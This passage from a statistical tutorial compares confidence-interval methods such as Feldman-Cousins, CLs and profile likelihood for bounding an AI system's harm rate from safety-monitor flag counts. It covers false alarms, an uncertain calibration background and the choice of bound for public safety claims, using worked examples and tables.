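Coverage is above 90% in every row, and the construction guarantees at least 90% for every other signal. Narsky computed coverage for signals from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.001, with backgrounds of 0, 1, 3 and 6, and found no value below the stated level. These results assume that the false-alarm rate is 3 in 10,000 and that flags on different outputs are independent.

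The excess over 90% arises because counts are whole numbers. For a true signal of 3, the counts from 3 to 10 have a total probability of 89.5%, which is half a percentage point short. The operator can't include part of a count, so they add the count of 2, which brings the total to 94.0%. In the normal case, where measurements are continuous, the region can stop at exactly 90%.

*Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (Cousins, Hymes and Tucker, 2009) describes two methods that statisticians have proposed for removing this excess coverage. Stevens suggested in 1950 adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which makes the count continuous and the coverage exact. But two operators with the same count would then report different harm rates, and hardly anyone uses the method. Lancaster's "mid-P" method from 1961 includes only half the probability of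 the observed count when testing each value. This gives shorter intervals, but coverage can fall below the stated level. For a safety claim about a single system, a few points of extra coverage seem better than a shortfall of unknown size.

### Two repairs

Feldman and Cousins also had to deal with two oddities that arise because counts are whole numbers. They call each a "mild pathology".

The first is that the range of signals compatible with a count can have a gap. With a background of 3.5 and no flags, the construction accepts signals from 0 to 0.75 and from 1.03 to 1.06, but none in between. For signals in the gap, the counts from 1 to 7 have a total probability of at least 90%, so the region is complete before 0 is added. Between 1.03 and 1.06, their total is just under 90%, so 0, the next count in the ranking, is added too. Feldman and Cousins include the gap and report 0 to 1.06.

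The second concerns different backgrounds. If the count stays the same and the operator expects more false alarms, real harm should account for less of the count, so the upper end should fall or stay where it is, but it doesn't always. With no flags, the upper end is 0.95 for a background of 3. It falls to 0.76 as the background approaches 3.45, then jumps to 1.08. Feldman and Cousins prevent such a rise by lengthening the intervals at the smaller backgrounds, so their table has 1.08 instead of 0.95 for a background of 3.

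Jelle (2023), in *Example: reproducing Feldman-Cousins*, recalculated the published table and found that the second repair adds at most about 0.4 to the upper end for signals below 15, and only when there are fewer flags than the background. An operator can reasonably leave it out, as Coakley, Splett and Simons (2008) do in *Frequentist Coverage Properties of Uncertainty Intervals for Weak Poisson Signals*. Both repairs only lengthen intervals, so neither can reduce coverage. For a signal of 1, the second repair raises coverage from 93.1% to 94.9% because it extends the interval for 0 flags to include that signal.

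### Pseudocode

The whole method, with the first repair but not the second, fits in a few lines:

```
function interval(observed, b, level):
    accepted = []
    for μ from 0 to 50 in steps of 0.005:
        for n from 0 to 150:
            P[n] = poisson(n, mean = μ + b)
            R[n] = P[n] / poisson(n, mean = max(n, b))

        region = []
        total = 0
        for n in falling order of R[n]:
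            add n to region
            total = total + P[n]
            if total >= level: stop adding

        if observed is in region:
            add μ to accepted

    return lowest and highest μ in accepted
```

The term max(n, b) is the background plus the best allowed signal. The limits of 50 and 150 are enough for the running example but too low for much larger counts. The operator divides both ends of the interval by N(t − f) to get harm rates.

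`interval(0, 3, 0.90)` returns 0 to 0.95. *Feldman-Cousins confidence interval construction for a single Poisson* has Python code that produces the same result for the same background and confidence level. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology distributes a free calculator, *FCpy*, and the R Project hosts a package called fcci.

### When flags are not rare

The Poisson formula fails when harm is common. Suppose a red team tries to provoke harmful behaviour with ten jailbreak prompts, and the same monitor flags 8 of the responses. With almost no background, the published Poisson interval for 8 flags is 3.96 to 13.99. Dividing by 10 × 0.7997 gives a harm rate between 50% and 175%. A rate above 100% is impossible, but the formula can produce one because the Poisson distribution allows more flags than responses.

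The binomial distribution uses the probability that the monitor flags any one output, p = f + π(t − f). Because π is between 0 and 1, p must be between f and t. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) uses the same model, with the same limits on p, to estimate from the results of an imperfect antibody test how many people have had a disease.

The steps are the same as before, with binomial probabilities in place of Poisson ones. For each count, the best allowed value p_best is n/N, except that the operator uses f if n/N is below f, and t if it is above t. The ratio is

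R = (p / p_best)ⁿ × [(1 − p) / (1 − p_best)]ᴺ⁻ⁿ.

Without the limits f and t, this is the ranking that Cousins and colleagues give for a simple proportion. In the pseudocode, the operator replaces the grid of signals with a grid of harm rates from 0 to 1, and the two Poisson probabilities with binomial ones at p and p_best. The result is already a harm rate, so the operator doesn't need to divide by N(t − f).

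For 8 flags among 10 outputs, the lower end of the 90% interval is p = 0.5. At that value, the counts from 3 to 7 rank highest and total 89.1%, just short of 90%, and the counts 2 and 8 tie for the next place. If p is slightly above 0.5, 8 ranks ahead of 2 and completes the region, but if p is slightly below 0.5, 2 is added instead. The upper end is p = 0.8, the detection rate. The formula π = (p − f)/(t − f) converts this interval to a harm rate between 62% and 100%.

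The upper limit on p matters here because the subtraction method can also produce estimates above 100%, such as 112% for nine flags. A monitor that detects 80% of harmful outputs would flag 8 out of 10 on average if all were harmful, so a ninth flag is due to chance, as is a count below the background.

*Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals* (2009) compares likelihood-ratio intervals with Clopper–Pearson intervals for 10 trials, at 68.27% confidence with no background. The likelihood-ratio intervals are shorter for every number of successes except 3 and 7, and their coverage never falls below the stated level. For the 10,000 outputs in the running example, the binomial and Poisson versions give practically the same result, and the Poisson version has the advantage of published tables.

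AI researchers often use resampling instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* draws 10,000 random resamples of its papers and calibration results, corrects the rate in each, and takes the middle 95% of the corrected rates as its interval. Unlike the binomial formula, this method accounts for groups of related comparisons and for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. But its intervals may contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated a simpler version using numbers from a COVID-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, where about 1.2% of people were estimated to have had the virus. In that simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 89.5% of the time.

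## Fewer flags than expected: the main objection and the rival bounds

Suppose two monitors each check 10,000 outputs from the same system, and neither raises a flag. Both detect 80% of harmful outputs. The first has the false-alarm rate of the running example, so its operator expected 3 false alarms. The second never raises a false alarm. The upper limit of the 90% Feldman-Cousins interval for the signal is 1.08 with the first monitor and 2.44 with the second. Dividing by the detection rate gives upper limits of 1.4 and 3.1 harms per 10,000 outputs. The operator of the worse monitor can therefore report a lower upper limit on harm, even though both monitors raised the same number of flags.

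Feldman and Cousins raise this objection themselves when they ask why researchers should get credit for expecting a background that never appeared.

The difference comes from how often each monitor would raise no flags if the signal were 1.5. Without false alarms, this would happen 22% of the time, so a 90% acceptance region has to include 0. With 3 expected false alarms, it would happen only 1.1% of the time, and the region is complete without 0 because the counts from 1 to 7 already have a total probability of 90.2%. The likelihood ratio that ranks the counts does not cause the difference. For a count of 0, R is e^(−μ) whatever the background, so a batch without flags favours a harmless system over one with a signal of 1.5 by the same factor, about 4.5, with either monitor.

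Many statisticians accept the likelihood principle, the rule that two results with the same likelihood ratios should support the same conclusions. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, acknowledges that the Feldman-Cousins method plainly breaks this rule when the count is zero, and credits the physicist Günter Zech with stressing the point.

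A count of 1 is affected as well as a count of 0. If the system is harmless, the monitor with 3 expected false alarms raises 0 or 1 flags in 20% of batches, and each time its upper end is below the perfect monitor's 2.44. But Giunti, in *Enhancing the physical significance of Frequentist confidence intervals*, calculated that the upper end for a count of 0 levels off at about 0.8 as the background grows, rather than falling to zero as some critics had supposed. Giunti still considers such bounds too strict to rely on, but accepts that their coverage is correct.

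### The KARMEN result

The objection mattered in practice in 1998. An experiment called LSND had reported signs of one type of neutrino changing into another, and a second experiment, KARMEN, was looking for the same effect. *Improved Probability Method for Estimating Signal in the Presence of Background*, by Roe and Woodroofe, reports that KARMEN had seen no events by that summer, although it expected 2.88 from background and another 1.0 to 1.5 if LSND was right.

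The Feldman-Cousins interval for the signal, 0 to 1.08, left out most of the LSND range, and the KARMEN group claimed to have almost excluded LSND's result. But a count of 0 was only 2.7 to 4.5 times as probable without the LSND effect as with it. The bound was so strict largely because there were no background events, which had a probability of 5.6% and was no evidence about whether neutrinos change type.

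### The average bound for a harmless system

Feldman and Cousins reply that the objection depends on reading a confidence interval as a degree of belief. A procedure can have its stated 90% coverage and still give very low bounds in a few batches that happen to have few flags. Anyone who wants the probability that the signal is below 1.08 has to combine the data with a prior, which describes their beliefs about the signal before they saw the count.

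They accept that readers need help to tell whether a bound is low because of luck or because the experiment is precise. When the count is below the background, they suggest also publishing the "sensitivity", which is the average upper end that the same experiment would get over many repetitions with no signal. For a background of 3, the operator multiplies the upper end for each count by the probability of that count in a harmless system, then adds the results. The total is 4.42, or 5.5 harms per 10,000 outputs.

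The table shows how the two numbers move in opposite directions as the background grows.

| Expected false alarms | Upper end with 0 flags | Average upper end, harmless system | Probability of 0 flags, harmless system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 3.28 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 3.94 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 1.08 | 4.42 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 1.01 | 4.83 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 5.18 | 0.7% |

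On average, the worse monitor still gives the worse bound. In Feldman and Cousins's example, an experiment that counts 2 events over a background of 3.5 would report both its upper limit of 2.7 and the average limit of 4.6, so readers could see that it had been lucky. KARMEN's average limit was about 4.4, roughly three to four times the signal that LSND's result implied, so it was unlikely to exclude that result without an unusually low background.

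The average bound doesn't depend on the count, so a team can also use it to choose a monitor's settings in advance. Suppose a looser threshold would raise the detection rate from 80% to 95%, but also raise the false-alarm rate from 3 to 10 in 10,000. With a background of 10, the average upper end is 6.76. Dividing that by 10,000 × (0.95 − 0.001) gives 7.1 harms per 10,000, compared with 5.5 at the stricter setting. If the aim is a low bound on the harm rate, the stricter setting is better.

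### Checking the false-alarm rate against a low count

A low count can also mean that the operator's estimate of the background is too high, so it helps to test separately how often a harmless system would produce so few flags. With a background of 3, the probability is 5.0% for no flags and 19.9% for 1 flag or fewer. If the probability is tiny, no harm rate fits the data well, and the assumed false-alarm rate is probably wrong.

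Tkachov (2009), in *Optimal confidence intervals for bounded parameters*, is blunter than Feldman and Cousins about such results. He argues that a measurement far below the physical limit is a reason to doubt the model of the experiment rather than welcome a tight bound. For a monitor, the model may be wrong because the operator measured f on a calibration set with more borderline cases than ordinary traffic contains, or because f has drifted since.

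Overstating f can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose the operator assumes 3 expected false alarms when the true figure is 1, and the system causes 2.5 harms per 10,000 outputs. The expected number of flags is then 3, instead of the 5 it would be if the assumption were correct. The Feldman-Cousins intervals for 0 and 1 flags are too low to contain the true rate, and those counts occur in 20% of batches. Coverage falls from 92.8% to 80%.

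With a background of 3, Feldman and Cousins's 1% warning cannot appear, because even a count of 0 has a probability above 1%. The warning becomes possible only when the background exceeds 4.6, which takes more than 15,000 outputs at this false-alarm rate. A useful test therefore needs a much larger batch.

With 100,000 outputs the background is 30 flags, and 17 or fewer would trigger the warning. If the system is harmless and the true false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000, the warning is triggered 98.6% of the time. If the true rate is 2 in 10,000, it is triggered only 30% of the time.

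Passing the test is only weak evidence that the operator's false-alarm estimate is right, because flags on harmful outputs can make up for an overestimate. Suppose the operator expects 30 false alarms, but the monitor raises only 20, plus 10 flags on harmful outputs. The total is 30, which is what the operator would expect from a harmless system. To rule this out, the operator needs fresh labelled outputs.

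### Betting against an interval

Critics of low bounds often feel that an interval can be right 90% of the time overall and still be unreliable for the data in hand. Cousins makes this idea precise with a betting game that the statistician Robert Buehler introduced in 1959.

Peter measures a quantity that can't be negative, in the same way as Physicist X, and gets x. Each time, he reports the standard 95% upper limit, x + 1.64, and offers odds of 19 to 1 that the true value is below it. Paula sees x but knows nothing else about the true value. She may bet against him or decline.

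If Paula bets every time, she breaks even at worst for Peter, since his limits are right exactly 95% of the time. But she can choose:

- If she bets only when x is below −1.64, she always wins, because Peter's interval is empty.
- If she bets only when x is below 0, Peter's limits are right at most 90% of the time.
- If she bets only when x is below 0.7, they are right at most 93.4% of the time, so fair odds would be about 14 to 1.

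These percentages hold whatever the true value is. The statistician Ronald Fisher called such a group a recognisable subset. Anyone can see from the data alone that a result belongs to it, and the stated confidence level is wrong for the results in it.

The same thing happens with monitor flags. With a background of 3, the standard 90% upper limit is 0.89 for 1 flag, and the interval for 0 flags is empty. Among batches with 0 or 1 flags, the intervals contain the true signal at most 80% of the time, and never if it is above 0.89. A reader who sees a 90% limit based on 1 flag therefore has good reason to be less than 90% confident in it.

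Paula can't win this way against Feldman-Cousins intervals. If the system is harmless, every interval for 0 to 5 flags contains the true rate of zero, so she would lose every bet against them. Cousins looked for other subsets in which the method always falls short and found none, but did not prove that none exist.

This answers only part of the objection. If the true rate is 3 harms per 10,000, the Feldman-Cousins intervals for 0 and 1 flags still exclude it. Paula would profit from betting against those intervals if she knew the rate was that high, but she can't learn that from the count alone.

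### Roe and Woodroofe's conditioning

Roe and Woodroofe think the bound for a count of 0 should not depend on the background. If a monitor raised no flags, the operator knows it raised no false alarms, so the number expected beforehand no longer matters. The bound should then be the one for a count of 0 without any background, for which the Feldman-Cousins upper end is about 2.4.

With 1 flag, the operator can't tell whether it was a false alarm, but does know that there was at most one. Roe and Woodroofe use this as a condition. They ask whether 1 flag is consistent with a signal of 2 when the background is 3:

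1. With a mean of 5, the probability of 1 flag or fewer is 4.0%, which would normally count against a signal of 2.
2. The probability of 1 false alarm or fewer is itself only 19.9%.
3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 20.3%, the probability of at most 1 flag given at most 1 false alarm.

At 20.3%, a signal of 2 is quite compatible with the data. Most of the apparent evidence against it came from the background happening to be low. Roe and Woodroofe then rank counts by a likelihood ratio, as Feldman and Cousins do, but replace each probability with its conditional version. For a background of 3, the upper ends of the intervals become 2.42 for no flags, 2.94 for 1 and 4.78 for 3. KARMEN's upper limit rises from 1.08 to 2.42, which no longer conflicts with LSND.

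However, Mandelkern and Schultz (2000), in *A Comment on the Roe-Woodroofe Construction of Poisson Confidence Intervals*, found that the construction lowers coverage to as little as about 87% for a background of 3 and about 78% for a background of 10. The running example reproduces the 87% figure. The interval for 6 flags starts at 0.42, so a signal of 0.4 is inside only the intervals for 0 to 5 flags, and those counts have a total probability of 87%. Mandelkern and Schultz restore the coverage by adjusting the intervals for 6 or more flags, mainly at their lower ends, and leave the bounds for low counts unchanged.

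Fraser, Reid and Wong object to the conditioning itself in *Inference for bounded parameters*. Statisticians often condition on something they have observed that carries no information about the unknown quantity, such as which of two instruments took a measurement. But nobody observes the number of false alarms, except when there are no flags and it must be zero. The condition also changes with the result. One flag gives the condition "at most 1 false alarm" and two flags give "at most 2", so every batch that meets the first condition also meets the second. Because the conditions overlap, they don't sort batches into separate groups in which anyone could count how often the intervals are right.

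Cousins found another problem when he applied the idea to normally distributed measurements. The method excluded a true value of zero whenever the measurement was positive, which happens half the time when the true value is zero.

### One bound for every low count

In *The Statistical Analysis of Gaussian and Poisson Signals Near Physical Boundaries*, Mandelkern and Schultz trace the problem to the estimate of the signal. They replace any negative estimate with zero, then apply Neyman's construction to this clipped estimate instead of the raw count. With a background of 3, the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 all give an estimate of zero. An acceptance region must include all four or none, so all four get the same interval.

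That interval runs from 0 to 4.69, and its upper end corresponds to 5.9 harms per 10,000. Without background, the upper end for 0 flags is 2.62. The worse monitor now gives the higher bound, as critics wanted. Coverage is at least 90% at every harm rate.

However, the bound does not rise steadily with the background. Lokhov and Tkachov (2014), in *Confidence intervals with a priori parameter bounds*, tabulate a close variant whose upper end for 0 flags is 4.76 at a background of 3, 4.26 at 3.5 and 5.16 at 4. As the background rises between whole numbers, the same counts share an interval but the operator subtracts more from it, so an operator can still get a lower bound by having slightly more false alarms.

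Lokhov and Tkachov favour the approach because it makes experiments comparable. Their example is a measurement at Mainz of the neutrino's squared mass, which can't be negative. Two analyses gave −1.2 and −0.6 square electronvolts, with an uncertainty of 3.04. The 95% Feldman-Cousins limits on the mass are 2.2 electronvolts for the first and 2.3 for the second, so the analysis the experimenters trusted less gives the stricter limit. With a single bound for all negative estimates, both analyses give 2.4. The same method gives 2.2 for a rival experiment at Troitsk, where the lower limit reflects a smaller uncertainty of 2.53.

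The method also protects against an overstated false-alarm rate. In the earlier case, where the operator expected 3 false alarms and the true figure was 1, the Feldman-Cousins intervals covered a rate of 2.5 harms per 10,000 in 80% of batches. The Mandelkern-Schultz intervals contain that rate for every count from 0 to 8, so they cover it in 99.6% of batches.

The operator loses the information in low counts. With no flags, the likelihood of a signal of 4 is 55 times lower than that of no signal. With 3 flags, it is only about 4 times lower. Mandelkern and Schultz report the same bound, 4.69, in both cases. Cousins quotes the statistician Leon Gleser's complaint that intervals of constant width reflect wishes from outside the model, and not necessarily what the data show. Cousins notes that if low bounds seem too confident, the better remedy is to admit uncertainty in the model. For a monitor,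 that means uncertainty about f.

Giunti proposes a smaller change to the Feldman-Cousins procedure, replacing the best allowed signal in the ratio with an average signal, which never falls below 1. Low counts then rank higher and get longer intervals, with upper ends of 1.86 for 0 flags and 2.49 for 1 flag. Coverage stays at 90% or more, but the bound for 0 flags still depends on the background.

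### A flat prior and the CLs ratio

The critics seem to want the probability that the signal is below some value, given the count. A Bayesian analysis gives this probability but needs a prior. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats all non-negative signals as equally plausible before the count.

The probability density of each signal after the count is then proportional to the Poisson probability of n flags with mean μ + b. To find the probability that the signal exceeds some bound U, the operator takes the area under this curve above U and divides it by the whole area above zero. Integrating by parts n times shows that the area above U equals the Poisson probability of at most n flags with mean U + b. The whole area is the same expression with U = 0. So

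P(μ > U, given n flags) = P(at most n flags, mean U + b) / P(at most n flags, mean b).

The 90% upper bound is the value of U that makes this ratio 10%. With no flags, the ratio is e^(−(U + b)) / e^(−b) = e^(−U), so the bound is 2.30 whatever the background. With a background of 3, the bound is 2.84 for 1 flag and 4.36 for 3 flags.

Particle physicists call the same ratio CLs and derive it without a prior. They start with the standard upper-limit test, which rejects a signal if a count as low as the one observed would be improbable with that signal present. They then divide that probability by the probability of such a low count with no signal. The division stops the operator from treating a low count as strong evidence against harm when the count would be unusual even in a harmless system. CLs rejects a signal at 90% confidence when the ratio is below 10%.

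The two formulas are identical, so the bounds are also identical for a Poisson count with a known background. Roe and Woodroofe state this equivalence in *Setting Confidence Belts* and suspect that it is more than a coincidence. Their earlier calculation of 20.3% for a signal of 2 and 1 flag is an example of this ratio. The integration explains the match, because a tail of the Poisson distribution over counts has the same area as a tail of the flat-prior distribution over signals.

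Lokhov and Tkachov leave CLs out of their comparison because they see no clear Bayesian or frequentist interpretation of it. That seems too harsh in this case, because the equivalence gives it a Bayesian interpretation and its coverage is guaranteed. CLs divides the standard upper-limit test's p-value by a probability, which cannot make it smaller. CLs therefore never rejects a signal that the standard test would keep, so its coverage is at least as high.

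The coverage of CLs bounds is often much higher than 90%. With a background of 3, the bound is at least 2.30 for every count, so coverage is 100% for signals up to 2.30. At 5 harms per 10,000, coverage is 97%, compared with 91.7% for the Feldman-Cousins intervals. CLs protects an operator from being misled by an unusually low number of false alarms, but its bounds are looser than 90% confidence requires.

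A guarantee for the upper bound does not extend to two-sided Bayesian intervals. Roe and Woodroofe propose the shortest interval that contains 90% of the probability under a flat prior. With a background of 3, its coverage ranges from about 86% to 96.6%. Raising some of the upper ends can bring the coverage closer to 90%, and this moves the upper end for 0 flags from 2.30 to 2.53.

Feldman and Cousins object to the flat prior. A prior that is flat in the signal μ is not flat in its logarithm or its square root, and Bayesian theory gives no reason to prefer one scale. The choice matters when there are few flags. With a prior proportional to 1/√μ, which they also mention, the bound for 0 flags falls from 2.30 to 1.35. A prior proportional to 1/μ gives no usable bound when there is a background, because it puts all the probability at a signal of zero.

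### The bounds side by side

The table gives each method's upper end for the signal with a background of 3. The figures in brackets are harms per 10,000 outputs.

| Method | 0 flags | 1 flag | 3 flags | Coverage | Effect of more background on the bound for 0 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and Cousins | 1.08 (1.4) | 1.88 (2.4) | 4.42 (5.5) | At least 90% | Lowers it |
| Giunti | 1.86 (2.3) | 2.49 (3.1) | 4.86 (6.1) | At least 90% | Lowers it less |
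| Roe and Woodroofe, conditional | 2.42 (3.0) | 2.94 (3.7) | 4.78 (6.0) | As low as 87% | None |
| Mandelkern and Schultz | 4.69 (5.9) | 4.69 (5.9) | 4.69 (5.9) | At least 90% | Raises it overall, with dips |
| Flat prior, upper bound | 2.30 (2.9) | 2.84 (3.6) | 4.36 (5.5) | At least 90% | None |
| CLs | 2.30 (2.9) | 2.84 (3.6) | 4.36 (5.5) | At least 90% | None |

The methods nearly agree when the monitor raises 3 flags, as many as the operator expected from false alarms, but when it raises none, the highest bound is more than four times the lowest. The choice of method therefore matters most when there are few flags, which is the kind of result a company would most like to publish.

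### Which bound to use

CLs is the best fit for a **public safety claim**, which usually has the form "at most so many harms per 10,000 outputs" and is read by people who can't inspect the monitor. The CLs ratio is at least e^(−U) for any count and background, so the bound on the signal can never fall below 2.30. CLs also has at least 90% coverage at every harm rate. In the running example, no company could use CLs to claim fewer than 2.9 harms per 10,000 from a single batch, however few false alarms it happened to get. An overstated f can still lower the bound when there are some flags, so the company should publish the low-count check too.

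But CLs gives only an upper bound. A company that might also want to report a lower bound after a high count should use Feldman-Cousins intervals from the start. If the count is low, it should publish the interval alongside the average upper bound that a harmless system would get. Giunti points out that methods with correct coverage are statistically equivalent only if the analyst chooses one before seeing the data.

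An **internal decision** calls for a Bayesian analysis, because the decision-maker has to weigh both the probability of harm and its severity. Feldman and Cousins agree that scientists should make decisions this way, with a prior that reflects their actual beliefs. Suppose a team will switch off its system if the harm rate is probably above 2 per 10,000. Under a flat prior, the probability that the rate is above that level is 20% after no flags, 28% after 1 flag and 50% after 3. The other intervals don't give the team this probability. If the team has evidence from earlier tests, it should base its prior on that evidence instead of using a flat one, and check how much the answer changes under other reasonable priors.

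None of these bounds is the right thing to publish for **pooling results**, because readers can't work out the count or the background from a bound of 1.08. Feldman and Cousins recommend publishing the count, the expected background and the factor that converts a signal into the quantity of interest, which for a monitor is N(t − f). Fraser and colleagues would publish the likelihood for every possible signal, which others can multiply by their own likelihoods.

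Suppose three teams each check 10,000 outputs of the same system with the same kind of monitor, and get 0, 1 and 3 flags. Their separate CLs bounds are 2.9, 3.6 and 5.5 harms per 10,000. Together they have 4 flags from 30,000 outputs, with 9 expected false alarms, and the CLs bound on the pooled harm rate is 1.4 per 10,000. This pooled bound can't be calculated from the three separate bounds alone. The pooled count is also a better check on the false-alarm rate f than the separate counts. If f is correct, a harmless system would produce 4 or fewer flags only 5.5% of the time, so the teams should measure f again before publishing the bound of 1.4.

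## When the false-alarm rate is itself an estimate

So far we have treated the running example's false-alarm rate of 3 in 10,000 as exact, but an operator has to estimate it from a calibration set. Suppose the monitor flagged 3 of 10,000 calibration outputs known to be harmless. That count is partly due to chance, so the true background b may be well above or below 3.

### What three false alarms establish

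The exact 95% interval for b runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If b were 0.62, the chance of 3 or more false alarms would be 2.5%, and if b were 8.77, the chance of 3 or fewer would also be 2.5%. The false-alarm rate could therefore be between about 0.6 and 8.8 per 10,000. If the monitor then raises 10 flags on 10,000 live outputs, the estimated harm rate is 11.7 per 10,000 using the lowest false-alarm rate in this range and 1.5 per 10,000 using the highest.

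An operator who ignores this uncertainty loses the coverage that Feldman and Cousins guarantee. Suppose the true background is 3 and the system causes no harm. The operator counts false alarms in 10,000 calibration outputs, uses that count as b, and computes a 90% Feldman-Cousins interval from the live flags. Summed over all pairs of counts, the probability that the interval excludes zero is 19.6%, compared with 8.4% when the operator knows b. Coverage for a harmless system is therefore about 80% rather than the intended 90%. Two thirds of the errors come from calibration sets with only 0 or 1 false alarms, which make an ordinary number of live flags look like evidence of harm.

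### Comparing two counts

The remedy is to model both counts. Let m be the number of harmless calibration outputs, y the number of false alarms among them, and τ = m/N the size of the calibration set relative to the live batch. Then

n ~ Poisson(μ + b) and y ~ Poisson(τb).

Physicists call this the on/off problem. An astronomer points a telescope at a possible source of gamma rays and counts n photons, then points it at empty sky nearby and counts y photons, all of them background.

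Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, recommend an exact test of whether there is any signal at all. If there is none, the live batch and the calibration set have the same false-alarm rate, so each flag comes from the live batch with probability 1/(1 + τ). Given a total of n + y flags, the number from the live batch follows a binomial distribution with that probability. The unknown background b has dropped out. The p-value, which is the probability of a live count at least as high as the observed one if no output is harmful, is

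p = P(X ≥ n), where X ~ Binomial(n + y, 1/(1 + τ)).

With 10 live flags and 3 false alarms in an equally large calibration set, there are 13 flags in total. If the system causes no harm, each flag is equally likely to have come from either set, so the probability that 10 or more are live flags is 378/8,192, or 0.046. If the operator knew that the expected number of false alarms, b, was exactly 3, the probability of 10 or more live flags would be 0.0011. Treating the estimate of b as exact therefore makes the probability about 40 times too small.

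Statisticians have known this test since the 1940s, but Cousins and colleagues found only one earlier paper that applied it directly to the on/off problem. The next table shows how, if the calibration set grows while its false-alarm rate stays at 3 in 10,000, the same 10 live flags become stronger evidence.

| Harmless calibration outputs | False alarms among them | p-value for 10 live flags | Fewest live flags with p below 0.05 |
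|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.046 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 9 | 0.009 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.0025 | 7 |
| b known exactly | – | 0.0011 | 7 |

The test never finds harm in a harmless system more often than its stated error rate, and with few flags it does so much less often. When the true background is 3 in both sets, a test with a stated error rate of 10% wrongly finds harm only 3.9% of the time. Cousins and colleagues report the same pattern across a wide range of backgrounds and calibration sizes, and attribute it to the counts being whole numbers.

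The binomial test doesn't give an interval for the harm rate. When the signal μ is above zero, the probability that a flag comes from the live batch is (μ + b)/(μ + b + τb), which again depends on the background b. An interval therefore has to account for every plausible value of b.

### Intervals with an uncertain background

One way is to use the most favourable background for each signal. This is the profile likelihood method, which Rolke, López and Conrad, in *Limits and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, studied for small counts. (A nuisance parameter is an unknown quantity, such as b, that affects the data but is not the one of interest.) For each possible signal μ, the operator:

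1. finds the background b̂(μ) that makes both observed counts most probable together;
2. divides that probability by the highest probability that any pair of signal and background can give, which produces a ratio λ(μ);
3. keeps μ in the 90% interval if −2 ln λ(μ) is at most 2.71.

The figure of 2.71 comes from large-sample theory. With enough data, −2 ln λ at the true signal exceeds it about 10% of the time. The best background has an exact formula:

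b̂(μ) = [s + √(s² + 4(1 + τ)yμ)] / [2(1 + τ)], where s = n + y − (1 + τ)μ.

With 10 live flags and 3 false alarms, the best-fitting background for a signal of zero is 6.5, halfway between the two counts. −2 ln λ is then 3.98, so the interval excludes zero. The interval for the signal runs from 1.27 to 13.59, or 1.6 to 17.0 harms per 10,000. If the operator knew that b was 3, the same method would give 3.3 to 16.4. Uncertainty about the background halves the lower end in this example and barely changes the upper end. A calibration set of 100,000 outputs with 30 false alarms gives 3.2 to 16.5, almost as good as knowing b.

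Rolke and colleagues simulated more than 25,000 combinations of signal, background and detection rate, and found good coverage with only slight shortfalls. But they had to correct the method for counts of zero, where the likelihood has no ordinary maximum. They did this by extrapolating from the limits for counts of 1 and 2. When they kept the signal non-negative but left out this correction, the true coverage of a 90% interval fell below 68% in some cases. Monitor operators will often need the correction, because with a false-alarm rate of 3 in 10,000, a calibration set of 1,000 harmless outputs contains no false alarms 74% of the time.

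Gary Feldman suggested in 2000 that the same idea could extend the Feldman-Cousins method, by using the best background for each signal when ranking the counts. Rolke and colleagues knew of no coverage studies of this version. An operator could guarantee coverage by building an acceptance region for every combination of signal and background, then keeping each signal compatible with the data for at least one background. Cousins and colleagues warn that this full construction typically gives intervals with more coverage than necessary.

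The main alternative is to average over the background. The operator describes their uncertainty about b with a probability distribution, averages the Poisson probability of each count over it, and uses the averaged probabilities to build the acceptance regions. *Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics* applied this approach to Feldman-Cousins intervals. The approach combines a Bayesian distribution over b with frequentist acceptance regions, so its coverage needs checking.

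Tegenfeldt and Conrad did that check by simulation in *On Bayesian Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Calculation*. They found coverage slightly above the stated level, and uncertainty about the background had little effect on coverage. However, they considered uncertainties of at most 40% of the background, and a background estimated from 3 false alarms has an uncertainty of about 58% (√3/3). They also described the uncertainty mainly with a normal distribution, which fits poorly here. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √3, it gives a 4% probability to backgrounds below zero, which the analyst has to cut off.

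The choice of distribution can matter a lot. Cousins and colleagues proved that averaging the p-value over the distribution implied by a Poisson calibration count and a flat prior gives exactly the binomial test's answer, 0.046 in the example. Averaging over a normal distribution has no such guarantee. In a case they cite, with a background of 100 and a calibration sample of the same size, results reported at five standard deviations had a true significance of only 4.2 standard deviations, which would make false discoveries more than 40 times as common as claimed. In the same case, the profile likelihood method's error rate was almost exactly as stated. Elsewhere, the method overstated the significance by at most about half a standard deviation.

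An interval's coverage also depends on what varies between repetitions. Conrad, Botner and colleagues distinguish between holding the true background fixed and letting it vary according to its uncertainty, in *Coverage Of Confidence Intervals For Poisson Statistics In Presence Of Systematic Uncertainties*. A monitor has one false-alarm rate, f, on a given stream of outputs, so the natural choice is to hold f fixed and draw a new live batch and a new calibration set for each repetition. The coverage figures here are calculated that way.

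*Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) points out that no theorem settles whether profiling or averaging has better coverage in small samples. For monitor flags, the binomial test is the safest way to decide whether there is evidence of any harm, and the profile likelihood gives a reasonable interval. Software for computing this interval includes the package described in *Limits, discovery and cut optimization for a Poisson process* (2009). An operator with only a few false alarms should simulate the interval's coverage at several harm rates before relying on it.

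### The limit on precision

Running a monitor on more live outputs is cheap, but it can't remove uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. If harm is rare, the variance of the harm rate estimated by subtracting the background is approximately

[f/N + f/m] / (t − f)².

The first term comes from the live batch and shrinks as N grows. The second comes from the calibration set and doesn't. With unlimited live outputs, the standard error is √(f/m)/(t − f), so the smallest harm rate that the operator can distinguish from zero is about

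z√(f/m) / (t − f),

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% error rate.

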